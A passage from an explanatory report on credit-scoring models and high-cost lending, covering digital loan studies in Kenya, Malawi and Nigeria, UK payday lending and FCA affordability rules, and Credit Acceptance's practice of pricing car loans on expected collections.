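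The 6.3-point improvement is uncertain. Its standard error is 3.0 points, so it is barely statistically significant, and with a narrower band of scores it shrinks to 5.2 points and is no longer significant. Across the whole band, 63% of people on each side of the cut-off had cut spending after a bad event. The improvement appears only when the researchers fit a sloping line on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. This method is standard and reasonable, but it makes the result depend on the slopes.

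The researchers didn't measure stress or mental health. They recorded whether customers defaulted on the first loan, but not what happened to those who defaulted, although M-Shwari reports borrowers to a credit bureau after 120 days without payment.

### Malawi: late payers kept the lender in profit

The Malawian loan, Kutchova, comes closest to profit scoring. When the telephone company Airtel relaunched it in July 2019, a scoring firm gave each of 590,000 customers a "predicted profitability", and about 44,000 of them qualified for a loan. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, suspect that this score predicted repayment, despite its name. They note that customers who repay late are the most profitable, and expect future scores to take this into account.

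The fees explain why. A borrower who repays within 15 days pays 10%. Missing that deadline adds 12.5%, and another 15 days adds 10%, for a total of 32.5%. Suppose defaulters repay nothing and the lender has no funding or handling costs. A customer certain to repay on time then earns the lender 10% of the loan. One who always takes more than 30 days to repay earns it more on average if their probability of default is below about 17%. A model trained on profit would therefore score many slow, risky payers above perfectly reliable ones, at the same advertised price.

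Borrowers repaid only 38% of Kutchova loans in full and on time. They repaid another 47% in full but late, and the average repayment was 105% of the sum lent. Kutchova depended on late fees. If everyone who repaid in full had paid no charge beyond the 10% fee, the average would have been below 98%, and the lender would have lost money.

Only 29% of borrowers knew the basic fee on Airtel's loans, about half knew when the loan was due, and fewer than half knew there was a late fee. Airtel's published terms listed the late fee as 2.5%, but it was actually 12.5%, a figure given in a text message the day before the deadline. Brailovskaya and colleagues discovered the real fee only when they received the loan records. About a fifth of late loans were repaid within a day of the deadline because the money was already in the borrower's account and Airtel collected it, along with the fee.

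To test whether better information helps borrowers, the researchers offered some of 26,467 newly eligible customers a 15-minute automated phone lesson on the cost of borrowing. The lesson clearly improved their knowledge, but it also made them slightly more likely to borrow and did not make them better at paying on time. The share who had defaulted at least once after nine months rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 19.7%. Many had apparently thought the loans cost even more, since 65% of those who finished the lesson said it made Kutchova seem cheaper. The lesson quoted the published late fee, which was far too low, but the researchers doubt that this explains the result because most customers had not known of any late fee.

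Even so, Brailovskaya and colleagues found no sign that access to the loans harmed borrowers on average. As in Kenya, they compared people just above and just below the cut-off. Of those below, 55% said they were satisfied with their finances, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those above. A broader index of financial security did not improve, and almost nobody used the loans to cope with emergencies. Half of the emergencies that required money required at least $26, and most borrowers could get only $1.40 at a time. The researchers left out income, spending and work because they expected such small loans to have little effect on them.

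The consequences of default were also unusually mild in Malawi. Airtel threatened to report defaulters to a credit bureau, but by January 2023 it had apparently never done so, and the main penalty was losing access to Kutchova. Late fees fell mostly on younger and better-educated customers, for whom 45 cents on a $1.40 loan was probably only a nuisance. Fees at the same percentages would hurt more on a $100 loan.

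### Nigeria: happier borrowers, with half the debt still to pay

The Nigerian experiment is the only one of the three to approve people at random, and the earlier account by Björkegren and colleagues describes its design in full. Between August 2019 and February 2020 the lender enrolled 46,937 new applicants. It approved half of them regardless of their score, unless its checks suggested fraud, and applied its normal cut-off to the rest. It also set the size of the first loan at random.

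Among applicants below the cut-off, approval raised borrowing from the lender by $30 on average over the three months. Those approved borrowed less from friends and family, and their well-being index score rose by 0.28 standard deviations, mainly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. Income, spending, savings and the ability to cope with shocks did not change measurably. Being offered a larger first loan made no difference to well-being.

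That is a very large effect for $30 of expensive credit. Björkegren and colleagues compare it with a review of cash transfer programmes, which gave people many times as much money and raised mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations. They suggest that small sums matter more when they arrive at the moment of need, and that borrowers may value knowing they can borrow again. Both explanations are plausible, but borrowers had not yet repaid 46% of the credit they had received when they were surveyed, so the researchers measured much of the benefit but less of the cost.

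The researchers invited all 46,937 applicants by text message, and the final sample of 1,618 is 3.4% of them. They weighted the answers to correct for differences in response between the groups, but the weights were based on when people enrolled, so they can't correct for borrowers in trouble who may have ignored a message connected with the lender. Of those who answered, 94% said they did not regret borrowing. The low response rate doesn't make the improvement in well-being spurious, but the survey is better evidence about the typical new borrower than about the worst-off.

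### What went wrong in Kenya

The Kenyan experience outside the M-Shwari study looks worse. Many non-bank companies began lending through apps with no financial regulator supervising them. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a news report, Parliament placed these lenders under the Central Bank of Kenya in response to widespread consumer complaints. The central bank's 2022 regulations reflect these complaints by prohibiting threats and obscene language in debt collection, and calls to people in the borrower's contact list. An app that can read a customer's phone to score them can also copy the names of their relatives and employer.

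These tactics weaken the protection that a lender's caution gives people like B1, and they also make default itself worse.

Blacklisting can also do harm out of proportion to the loan. A one-dollar loan can bring only a small benefit, but a bad entry at a credit bureau can deter a bank from making the borrower a business loan years later. Most phone borrowers are not about to apply for one, since only 6% of households in the M-Shwari survey had a bank loan, so the damage would fall on a few people, and late. M-Shwari waits 120 days before reporting a borrower to a credit bureau. With that delay, a survey done after three months, like the Nigerian one, would have missed the damage entirely.

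Each of the three studies measured the effect of access to one lender, which makes the effects of borrowing from several at once harder to judge. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' 2016 survey, M-Shwari accounted for 93% of the digital loans in the sample. In Nigeria a few years later, a third of the people surveyed had also borrowed from other digital lenders. Someone who takes a new loan to repay an old one may be harmed by the combination, but a trial that adds or removes a single lender measures only the effect added by that lender.

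### Kenya's rules for digital lenders

Non-bank lenders in Kenya have needed a licence since March 2022. Kipkemoi (2026), in *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders*, reports that the central bank had received more than 800 applications by July 2026, and that it examines applicants' business models, their consumer protection measures and the fitness of their owners and managers. That list does not include scoring models, though a supervisor could presumably ask about them when examining business models or consumer protection. Kenya had 281 licensed digital lenders at the start of October (Capital FM, *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281*, 2026).

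Regulation has not slowed the market. The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) reports that outstanding digital loans reached 153.8 billion shillings, about $1.18 billion, in June 2026. Loans have also grown larger. Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow for food, fees* puts the average at about $125, more than thirty times the typical M-Shwari loan in the study, partly because licensed lenders also finance assets, businesses and education, which M-Shwari's small loans were never meant to do. Even so, the reassuring evidence comes from loans of a few dollars, and most of the money Kenyans now owe on digital loans is in loans nobody has tested in this way.

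In October 2026 the governor of Kenya's central bank, Kamau Thugge, published new regulations for non-deposit-taking credit providers, a class that includes digital lenders. Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* reports steep fee increases and a one-million-shilling fine for paying the annual fee late. These costs will burden small lenders most.

The order in which repayments are applied may matter more to borrowers. Under the new regulations, a borrower's money goes first to principal, then to fees, and then to interest, according to Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans*, in which analysts complain that the rule is unclear. A borrower who owes 1,000 shillings plus a 75-shilling charge and pays back 500 still owes 575 shillings of principal if the payment covers the charge first, or 500 of principal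 plus the charge if it covers the principal first. If the lender charges its next 7.5% on principal alone, paying principal first saves the borrower about six shillings, and the saving grows with every month of delay. If the lender charges on everything outstanding, as M-Shwari did, the borrower owes the same either way. So the rule would make slow payers less profitable only if lenders may not charge interest on unpaid charges.

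### Why a good average can hide a harmed minority

In Kenya, 6.3 fewer people in every hundred cut spending after a bad event among those with access to the loans than among those without it. The loans could have spared about six people per hundred and hurt nobody, or spared about sixteen and pushed ten others into cutting back. The researchers cannot tell which, because they observe each person either with access or without it, never both.

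How many people would a study need to find the losers? Suppose that 5% of applicants suffer some serious setback within a year even without a loan, and that borrowing causes one for two more people in every hundred. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

people in each group = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the share of people without access to the loan who suffer a setback, and p₁ is the share among those with access. If everyone with access borrows and nobody without it does, p₀ is 5% and p₁ is 7%. Incomplete take-up shrinks the gap, as in the South African trial, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size.

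| Study design | Gap between the groups | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone approved borrows, nobody refused does | 2 points | 4,400 |
| Random approval, raising borrowing by 37 points as in Nigeria | 0.74 points | 29,000 |
| Random approval, raising borrowing by 24 points as in Kenya | 0.49 points | 66,000 |
| Comparison at a cut-off, with the same 24 points | 0.49 points | About 260,000 |

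The last row is four times the one above it because a comparison at a cut-off has to estimate the slopes as well as the jump. In the M-Shwari study, this roughly doubled the standard error, from the 1.5 points a randomised trial of the same size would have given to 3.0, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Only 156,000 of the customers who opened accounts in the quarter Bharadwaj and colleagues studied were within ten points of the cut-off. Even if the researchers had interviewed all of them, they would have had a good chance of missing the harm.

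Researchers could follow tens of thousands of people at little cost, and more cheaply than through interviews, if they could match a lender's random approvals to a credit bureau's files. In the Nigerian trial, however, only people below the cut-off would have been informative. The matched records would show whether the loans led to blacklisting, but not whether borrowers received threatening phone calls or skipped meals, because credit bureaus don't record these.

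Studying the applicants most at risk would help far more. Suppose all the harm falls on one tenth of applicants, perhaps those who already owe money to several lenders. Borrowing would then cause a setback for 20 in every hundred of them, and a trial of about 450 such people would probably detect it, even with Nigerian rates of take-up. Researchers would have to choose the group before seeing the results, because a search through dozens of groups is likely to turn up one that, by chance, seems to have suffered. People with several loans at once are the obvious choice in Kenya, which has 281 licensed lenders.

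## Payday lending in the United Kingdom: Wonga, evidence from loan cut-offs, and the affordability rules

Unlike the researchers who studied phone loans in Africa, researchers in the United Kingdom could follow borrowers' other debts over time. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending there, collected the records of nearly every payday loan from 2012 and 2013 and had a credit bureau match the borrowers to their credit files.

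A payday loan is a small sum, usually repaid in one go, with interest, on the next payday. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, put the average British loan at £260 for 17 days. About one adult in ten applied for one in 2012 or 2013. In 2013 lenders made 10 million loans to 1.6 million people, an average of about six each.

### Wonga

About 80% of British payday loans began with an online application, and software usually made the decision. The BBC's *Wonga, Once Hailed as Innovator, Now Charged for Predatory Lending* (2014) reports that Wonga, the best-known lender, presented itself as a technology start-up whose "affordability algorithms" could decide in minutes. The report attributes that speed to lax standards and thin credit checks.

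Payday lenders could profit from such loans without predicting profit. Nearly all of them charged every customer the same price, so their scores, as Gathergood and colleagues explain, mostly reflected the probability of default. Rates averaged about 500% a year before compounding, or £61 on the average loan. At that price, a lender would break even with about 19% of its loans in default, assuming defaulters repaid nothing and ignoring running costs.

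Customers also gave online lenders a "continuous payment authority", which let the lender try repeatedly to collect money from a bank account at almost no cost. Storefront lenders in the United States typically had to send someone to a bank branch for each attempt.

The FCA took over consumer credit in April 2014 and asked Wonga how often it lent to the same people again. The answer suggested that the firm was not adequately checking whether customers could sustain the repayments. Under an agreement that the FCA announced that October, Wonga wrote off the balances of about 330,000 customers who were more than 30 days in arrears. About 45,000 others, who were less far behind, could repay over four months without interest or charges. The total in The Independent's *Wonga forced to write off £220 million of debt across 330,000 customers* works out at about £670 a customer. That is more than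 two and a half times the average payday loan, so interest, charges and repeat borrowing had probably increased many of these debts, although Wonga's original loans may have been larger than average.

Wonga's chairman, Andy Haste, admitted that the firm had "lent to people we should not have lent to", according to a news report archived by News Sniffer (2014). Wonga had already agreed that June to compensate late payers for sending them letters from law firms that did not exist. The charity Citizens Advice, in *Wonga not only firm ‘guilty’ of lack of checks for loans*, called the lack of checks a widespread problem in the industry.

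Lenders already had a legal duty to assess borrowers' creditworthiness. Gough Square Chambers (2017), a group of barristers, traces this duty to an informal assessment that lenders made in their own interests. The Office of Fair Trading, then the regulator, issued guidance on irresponsible lending in 2010. The Consumer Credit Act required a creditworthiness assessment from February 2011, and that requirement moved into the FCA's own rules in April 2014. Wonga therefore had a duty to assess its customers when it made most of the loans it wrote off. The difference in 2014 was that a regulator asked for figures on repeat lending and acted on them.

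The write-off helped only people who were in arrears at the time. Over the next few years, former customers who had repaid in full also asked for their interest back, arguing that Wonga should never have lent to them. Wonga could not pay all the claims and went into administration, a form of insolvency, in August 2018. Claimants received about 4% of what it owed them.

### The 2015 price cap

In December 2013 Parliament instructed the FCA to limit what payday lenders could charge. The FCA's *Detailed rules for the price cap on high-cost short-term credit* (2014) set a cap that took effect on 2 January 2015. Daily interest and fees may not exceed 0.8% of the sum borrowed, default charges may not exceed £15, and total interest and fees may not exceed the sum borrowed. Someone who borrows £100 for 30 days and repays on time pays at most £24 in interest and fees.

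That £24 is equivalent to 292% a year without compounding, or about 1,270% with compounding, which is how British lenders calculate an APR. Compounding is also much of the reason that the pre-cap rates above 5,000% reported in the University of Nottingham's *Society and communities* look so shocking.

On the average loan of £260 for 17 days, the cap reduces the most a lender can charge from about £61 to £35, which lowers its break-even default rate from 19% to 12%. A lender that could profitably accept somebody with a 15% chance of default now loses money on them and has a reason to refuse. The FCA intended the cap to lead lenders to refuse some borrowers. In its consultation, the FCA (2014) estimated that 89% of the people who would otherwise get a loan still would, and it listed protecting people whose finances would get worse if they borrowed as one of the cap's benefits.

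The cap also limits what a lender can earn from slow payers, who kept the Malawian phone lender in profit. A customer who takes 60 days to repay a 30-day loan of £100 can owe about £63 in interest and default charges, against £24 for one who pays on time. The charges reach their £100 limit after about 106 days. A model trained on profit could still score late payers somewhat higher, but the cap greatly reduces the extra profit from people whose debts drag on for a year.

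### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

John Gathergood, an economist at Nottingham, led the FCA's analysis for the cap. His later study with Benedict Guttman-Kenney and Stefan Hunt, who both worked at the FCA while they wrote it, used the same cut-off comparison as the M-Shwari study in Kenya. The FCA had an interest in finding harm because it had just intervened in the market, but the method gives researchers little room to influence the result.

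The researchers had the credit scores and cut-offs used by eleven large lenders, which together made about 90% of all payday loans. They studied 735,192 first-time applicants. Applicants did not know the cut-offs, so they could not adjust their applications to clear them, and the researchers found no sign of scores bunching just above the cut-offs. Applicants on either side had also borrowed and missed payments at similar rates in the year before applying.

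Refused applicants could try another lender, which would have blurred the comparison. Because the data covered nearly the whole market, the researchers could count someone as a borrower if they got a payday loan from any lender within seven days. People just above a cut-off were 45 percentage points more likely to get one than people just below it. The effect of the loan itself is then

effect of a loan = jump in the outcome at the cut-off ÷ jump in the chance of getting a loan

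For example, if the share of people missing payments rises by 14 percentage points at the cut-off, the loan raised that share by about 31 points (14 ÷ 0.45) among those who borrowed because they passed.

| Effect of a first payday loan on marginal borrowers | First 6 months | 6 to 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment on other credit | No clear change | Up 31 points, from about 46% |
| Went over the overdraft limit | Up 12 points | Up 13 points, from about 39% |
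| Other debts in default, as a share of all debt | Down 4 points | Up 7 points |

Month-by-month estimates show that, right after getting the loan, borrowers were less likely to go over their overdraft limit and had less of their other debt in default. These improvements lasted one to three months, depending on the measure. Once the loan fell due, borrowers became worse off on these measures and stayed so for the rest of the year. Going over an overdraft limit brought a penalty fee and a mark on the borrower's credit file.

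The early relief may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The last row of the table divides defaulted debts by total debt, including the payday loan, so taking out the loan lowers the ratio even if nothing else changes. The same effect holds down the later rise, which makes that rise more convincing. The researchers also used a strict standard for statistical significance because they were testing many outcomes. The increases in missed payments and overdraft breaches meet it, but the early fall in the default share does not.

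Borrowers used the payday loan on top of other credit rather than in place of it. In the first six months they made 0.59 more applications for other loans and cards than they otherwise would have, on a base of 1.15, and their balances on other credit were about 65% higher in the second half of the year. The estimate for balances is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only people very close to the cut-off. Gathergood and colleagues cannot tell why people borrowed more. Approval may have encouraged them to apply elsewhere, lenders may have approached them, or they may have wanted a cheaper loan to pay off the payday loan.

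The Nigerian trial measured borrowers' well-being after three months, when almost half the credit was still unpaid. A British survey at the same point might well have found the initial relief and missed most of the later harm. The Nigerian loans were smaller and the borrowers had fewer other debts to fall behind on, so the same reversal may not have happened there, but the trial measured well-being too early to detect one.

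The credit files omit rent and local taxes, and they do not record what the loans paid for, which may have mattered more than a missed card payment. Gathergood and colleagues argue that the cash must have been worth an extremely large amount to marginal borrowers for the loans to have left them better off overall. The results date from before the price cap and the stricter checks, so they describe the loans that prompted the rules rather than those sold since.

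To get some idea of how loans affect applicants far from the cut-offs, the researchers ran ordinary regressions on all applicants, controlling for income, age, housing and other characteristics. The link between getting a loan and later financial trouble grew stronger as scores fell. Among people with the best scores, borrowers were slightly less likely to exceed their overdraft limits than similar applicants without a loan. Lenders did not approve applicants at random within each score band, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the comparisons at the cut-offs. If they are roughly right, a lender that lowered its cut-off would add the borrowers its loans hurt most.

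### Do borrowers see it coming?

Studies of payday loans in the United States have reached different conclusions. Melzer's *The Real Costs of Credit Access* used geographic differences in the availability of payday loans and found that access made it harder for low-income households to pay mortgages, rent and utility bills. Gathergood and colleagues cite other American studies which found that the loans helped people through disasters, or that people turned to bounced cheques and costly overdrafts when their states banned the loans.

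Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania reached a milder conclusion about Britain. In *High Cost Credit And Borrower Reputation*, they studied how expensive borrowing affects a person's standing with other lenders. According to Gathergood and colleagues, a later version of this work found that applying for a payday loan lowered people's credit scores whether or not they got it, and that the loan itself did not lower them further. The researchers had data from only one lender, which had about 2.3% of the market and made unusually long six-month loans. They also could not see whether rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere. If many did, the comparison would understate the effect of borrowing.

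*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers high-interest lending from the borrower's side. People who foresee that they will borrow repeatedly may be knowingly accepting the costs, but those who expect to repay once and then keep borrowing are making a mistake from which lenders profit.

The experiment ran in 41 shops of a large payday lender in Indiana in early 2019. Customers who had just taken out a loan, typically at 391% APR, estimated the chance that they would borrow from any payday lender again in the next eight weeks. The researchers checked the answers against a state database of payday loans. On average, borrowers put the chance at 70%, and 74% of those without any special incentive did borrow again. The researchers also surveyed 103 experts, who had expected borrowers to underestimate the chance by about 30 percentage points.

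People who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, roughly a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers were right on average.

Foreseeing repeat borrowing is different from wanting it. The researchers offered a reward of $100 to borrowers who stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks, and asked how much guaranteed money they would accept instead. For someone who is content with their own future choices and indifferent to risk, the reward is worth about

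$100 × (1 − average predicted chance of borrowing)

where the average is between the chance with the reward and the chance without it. A person who expects the reward to cut that chance from 70% to 50% should accept $40. Borrowers valued the reward about 30% more highly than this formula implies, even though the guaranteed money was safer. They were paying for a reason to stay out of debt, and 90% said they would like at least some extra motivation to do so. From these answers the researchers estimated that people give a future cost only about 74% to 83% of the weight they would want to give it if they were deciding calmly in advance.

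When Allcott and colleagues put these estimates into a model of borrowing and repayment, a ban on payday loans made borrowers worse off. In some versions of the model, limits on repeat borrowing made them better off because the limits got them to repay sooner, as they wanted to. The model uses borrowers' choices as evidence of how much a loan is worth to them, and it assumes they make no mistakes beyond the two the experiment measured. It therefore leaves out borrowers who overestimate how much the money will help or don't know about a cheaper loan.

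The American and British results conflict less than they seem to. A survey of people borrowing on a given day mostly reaches regular customers, who know what they are doing. The British cut-off study followed first-time applicants, who are the most likely to misjudge how much they will borrow. A newcomer who expects to borrow once and then needs several more loans could also plausibly miss payments on other debts six months later. The British rules of 2014 and 2015 did not ban payday loans, but they included limits on rollovers, the type of rule that did best in the American model.

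### What a model trained on long-run profit would have approved

If regular customers borrow again and again, a lender's profit depends on finding them, and not only on whether applicants repay their first loan. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) uses the accounts of a British lender that lent between £200 and £2,000, usually for less than six months, at an average of more than 600% APR. The lender collected repayments weekly and let customers in good standing after a month top up the loan to its original size. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit between applicants, and top-ups over the next year or two accounted for much of the rest.

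Staff in the lender's 24 branches interviewed new customers and decided whether to approve them, but could not change the price or size of the loan. Their bonus rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Staff turnover was 10% a month, so the lender could hardly have based their pay on the profits a loan had made after two years.

A rotation system assigned new customers almost at random among staff who served the same nationality. Strict and lenient staff therefore saw similar people, and the applicants whom only the lenient staff approved were the marginal borrowers. Estimates based on 45,507 applications and 254 staff show that marginal borrowers defaulted on about 45% of first loans, compared with 35% for all borrowers, though many were still profitable. Marginal immigrant borrowers brought in £570 more than marginal British-born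 ones, and older borrowers £347 more than younger ones. The most likely reason is that immigrants and older applicants had less cash to spare, so they were more likely to miss early payments but also to keep borrowing.

The researchers then trained two machine-learning models on the same applications, one to predict default and one to predict long-run profit. To test the models without guessing how refused applicants would have behaved, they started with the loans made by the most lenient fifth of staff and calculated what would have happened if a further 8.5% of applicants had been refused.

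| Who chooses the extra refusals | Change in profit per applicant | Change in default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The next most lenient staff | Down £29 | Down 2.3 points |
| The credit score the lender bought | Up £9 | Down 0.5 points |
| A machine-learning model | Up £38 (trained on profit) | Down 4.8 points (trained on default) |

Staff earned bonuses for cutting defaults, and they lost the lender money by turning away the kind of customers who missed early payments and then borrowed for years. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that choosing by the profit model would have earned the lender £55 (21%) more per applicant, and £163 more on marginal decisions. Those two figures assume that refused applicants would have been exactly as profitable as the model predicted, so the £38 in the table is the safer estimate. All the figures are payments received minus money lent, and exclude the cost of running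 branches.

A profit model would therefore have approved more immigrants and older people. Immigrants were 2.1 times as likely as British-born applicants to be in the top quarter for predicted profit, and older applicants 2.6 times as likely as younger ones. Athey and colleagues found the reverse in South Africa and the Philippines, where profit-based selection favoured better-off applicants. Those lenders earned their money on one loan at a time, so they profited most from customers who repaid. The British lender profited most from customers who kept topping up their loans, which people with irregular incomes did most.

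Dobbie and colleagues present the model as a way to both raise profit and remove bias, since it would end a preference for British-born and younger applicants that had no basis in profit. They could not measure whether the loans did borrowers any good. Equal access would correct an injustice if the loans help borrowers, but would spread harm more evenly if they leave marginal borrowers missing other payments. The cut-off study gives some reason to fear such harm, though the loans Dobbie and colleagues studied ran longer and were repaid in instalments. In the lender's accounts, a customer who tops up for two years because the credit is useful looks the same as one who cannot get out of debt.

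### Risk to the lender and risk to the customer

The FCA rewrote its rules on checking borrowers in 2018. *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (FCA, 2017), the consultation that led to the new rules, includes a diagram contrasting lending that is profitable and affordable with lending that is profitable but unaffordable. The CCTA (2017), a trade body for lenders, considered the diagram the easiest way to understand what the regulator wanted, and noted that the FCA had needed 57 pages and a 34-page annex to clarify it.

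The final rules are in section 5.2A of the FCA's consumer credit sourcebook (CONC). *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit*, a briefing by the law firm Walker Morris, explains that they divide creditworthiness into "credit risk", the risk to the lender, and "affordability risk", the risk that the customer will be unable to make the repayments. For a loan to be affordable, the customer should be able to repay it without borrowing more, missing other payments they are legally obliged to make, or significantly damaging their finances. The loans in the cut-off study failed the first two conditions, since borrowers took on more credit and missed payments on other debts.

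Under the FCA's *Creditworthiness assessment* (2018), a lender may not make a loan unless it can demonstrate that it carried out a creditworthiness assessment and had "proper regard" to what it found about affordability. This is weaker than the outright duty to refuse that the European Union has adopted. Lenders must also ignore any third-party guarantee when they assess affordability, because a guarantee makes the lender more likely to be repaid without making the loan more affordable for the customer.

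An invented example shows why the two risks are separated. A customer takes home £1,300 a month and needs £1,150 of it for rent, bills and food. She borrows £260 for 17 days at the capped price and owes £295 on payday. The lender collects it from her account that morning, leaving her with £1,005, which is £145 less than she needs. She then either pays the rent late or borrows another £260.

The lender's records show a loan repaid in full and on time. A model trained on default will learn to approve people like her. A model trained on profit will rate her even more highly if she borrows repeatedly, because six such loans a year earn £212 in interest. With more data and a better algorithm, both models would identify her more reliably as a good customer, which she is from the lender's point of view. An affordability check would reject her, because she has £150 to spare and a payment of £295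 to make.

The distinction depends on whose loss the lender is trying to predict, so it holds whether the lender uses a scorecard, a neural network or a clerk. It also explains how Wonga's customers could be repaying their loans while its checks were inadequate, and why the FCA looked at repeat lending, which a lender may interpret as customer loyalty.

A lender could use machine learning to assess affordability if the model predicted a suitable outcome, such as missed payments to other creditors over the following year. A 2017 FCA paper by Guttman-Kenney and Hunt set out a framework for predicting unaffordable loans. Such a model would still predict who will be in difficulty, not whether the loan will cause it. Some of those people would have missed payments without the loan, and a few might have missed more.

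The rules have weaknesses. The lender decides, at least initially, what counts as a reasonable assessment, and the FCA told firms that it did not want to restrict how they judge credit risk. Figures for household spending are often rough estimates. The FCA's *Creditworthiness and affordability* also corrected lenders who thought affordability was a separate obligation, when it is part of assessing creditworthiness. Even so, the FCA's *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2018) states the aim clearly enough for a court or an ombudsman to apply. The lender must consider whether the customer can repay affordably, without significant effects on their wider financial situation, as well as whether they will repay.

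### The Consumer Duty and the dispute over AI rules

Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required British financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms must monitor these outcomes and act on what they find. The duty continues after a loan is approved, whereas CONC 5.2A applies mostly at approval. A payday lender that has read the cut-off study would struggle to argue that missed payments on other debts are unforeseeable. A lender whose profit model favours people who top up for two years would have to investigate why they do so.

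The FCA has said it does not plan to write separate rules for artificial intelligence, because the existing Consumer Duty and the regime that holds named senior managers responsible for their part of a firm already apply to whatever technology the firm uses. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises financial regulators, criticised this as a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers to serious harm. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to show they have controlled the risks.

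On credit models, the FCA has the stronger argument in principle. The duty to assess affordability doesn't depend on how a lender makes its decisions, and a special rule for machine learning would not have covered Wonga if its software had been a simple scorecard. The committee has a point about practice, because CONC 5.2A governs the assessment of each customer. A lender can formally comply with it while a separate model, trained on profit, decides which of the customers who pass will see an offer, how much they can borrow and when the lender invites them to top up.

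Guidance could deal with this by asking lenders to repeat the FCA's test. Any lender with a cut-off can compare the credit files of applicants just above and just below it a year after they applied. A large lender would have enough applicants to detect effects the size of those in the 2012–13 data, and a regulator could pool the records of smaller ones, as the FCA did with data from eleven lenders.

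## Credit Acceptance: car loans priced on expected collections

Credit Acceptance, a Michigan company that finances used cars for people with poor credit, forecasts how much money it will collect from each loan, whereas Wonga's software estimated whether a customer would default. The forecast includes money collected by any means, including selling a repossessed car or suing the borrower. The company pays the car dealer less than the forecast amount, so it can make money on a loan even if the borrower defaults. In January 2023 two government agencies sued the company, accusing it of lending without regard to whether borrowers could repay. This is probably the clearest allegation so far that a lender uses a model to profit from people it expects to default.

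### How the company decides what to pay for a loan

Credit Acceptance lends to car buyers through dealers. The buyer signs a contract with the dealer to pay for the car in monthly instalments. The dealer passes the contract to Credit Acceptance, which pays the dealer part of its value straight away and collects the instalments. According to Credit Acceptance's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual filing with the American securities regulator, 15,745 dealers passed it 337,411 loans that year. About 80% of the loans went to people with a credit score below 650 or no score.

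While the dealer and the buyer negotiate, the dealer enters the buyer's details into Credit Acceptance's software. A statistical model compares the proposed loan with similar past loans, using the buyer's credit report and application, the car and the terms of the deal. It produces a score, which is the percentage of the total principal and interest due that the company expects to collect. The company uses this forecast to set the advance, the amount it pays the dealer, at the level it expects to be most profitable.

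The average loan in 2025 required the borrower to pay $25,423 over five years. Credit Acceptance expected to collect 67% of that, or about $17,000, and advanced the dealer 45%, or $11,428. On about a quarter of the loans, it keeps everything it collects. On the others, it recovers its collection costs, takes a fee of about 20% of collections, recovers the advance and pays the dealer whatever is left. The chance of a later payment gives dealers some reason to bring in borrowers who will pay.

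The gap between the forecast and the advance also protects the company when the forecast is too high. It first expected to collect 67.5% of the payments due on its 2022 loans and now expects 59.3%. It advanced only 47.4%, so it should still collect more than it paid out, but it must cover its running costs and the interest on its own debts from the difference.

Donald Foss founded Credit Acceptance in 1972 to collect debts from customers of his own car dealerships, and it began paying advances to other dealers in the 1980s. The company's way of making a profit is therefore decades older than modern machine learning. In the *2025 Annual Report*, the chief executive says the company has only begun to build AI tools for underwriting.

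### An invented loan

Suppose a dealer buys a car for $5,000 and sells it for $9,000. The buyer pays $1,000 down and finances $8,000 at an APR of about 21.5%, to be repaid in 48 monthly instalments of $250, or $12,000 in all. The lender scores the loan at 60%, so it expects to collect 60% of the $12,000, or $7,200, which is less than the $8,000 financed. It pays the dealer $5,000 and keeps everything it collects. The dealer makes $1,000 on the day of the sale.

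| | Borrower stops after 6 payments | Borrower stops after 20 payments | Borrower pays in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalments paid | $1,500 | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| Car sold at auction, after costs | $2,500 | $1,500 | – |
| Collected later through a lawsuit | $700 | $700 | – |
| **Total the lender collects** | **$4,700** | **$7,200** | **$12,000** |
| **Lender's gain over its $5,000 advance** | **−$300** | **$2,200** | **$7,000** |
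| Borrower's total payments, with the down payment | $3,200 | $6,700 | $13,000 |
| Debt the borrower still owes | About $4,100 | About $3,300 | None |
| Borrower keeps the car | No | No | Yes |

The gains exclude the lender's funding and operating costs. A borrower who stops after 20 payments has paid $6,700 for less than two years' use of a car that cost the dealer $5,000. She still owes $3,300, although the lender has already collected exactly what it forecast.

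Credit Acceptance's chief executive calls it a misconception that the business depends on consumer distress, and says the company would make the most money if customers paid off their loans. The example supports him, since the lender gains more than three times as much from a borrower who pays in full. But the lender loses money only if she stops paying within about the first seven months, while she loses the car if she stops at any time in four years.

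A score of 60% describes the average for a group rather than any one borrower. The score would be the same if everyone in the group stopped after 20 payments, or if about a third paid in full and the rest stopped after six. The lender gains an average of $2,200 a loan in both cases, but in the first case nobody keeps the car.

### What the CFPB and New York alleged

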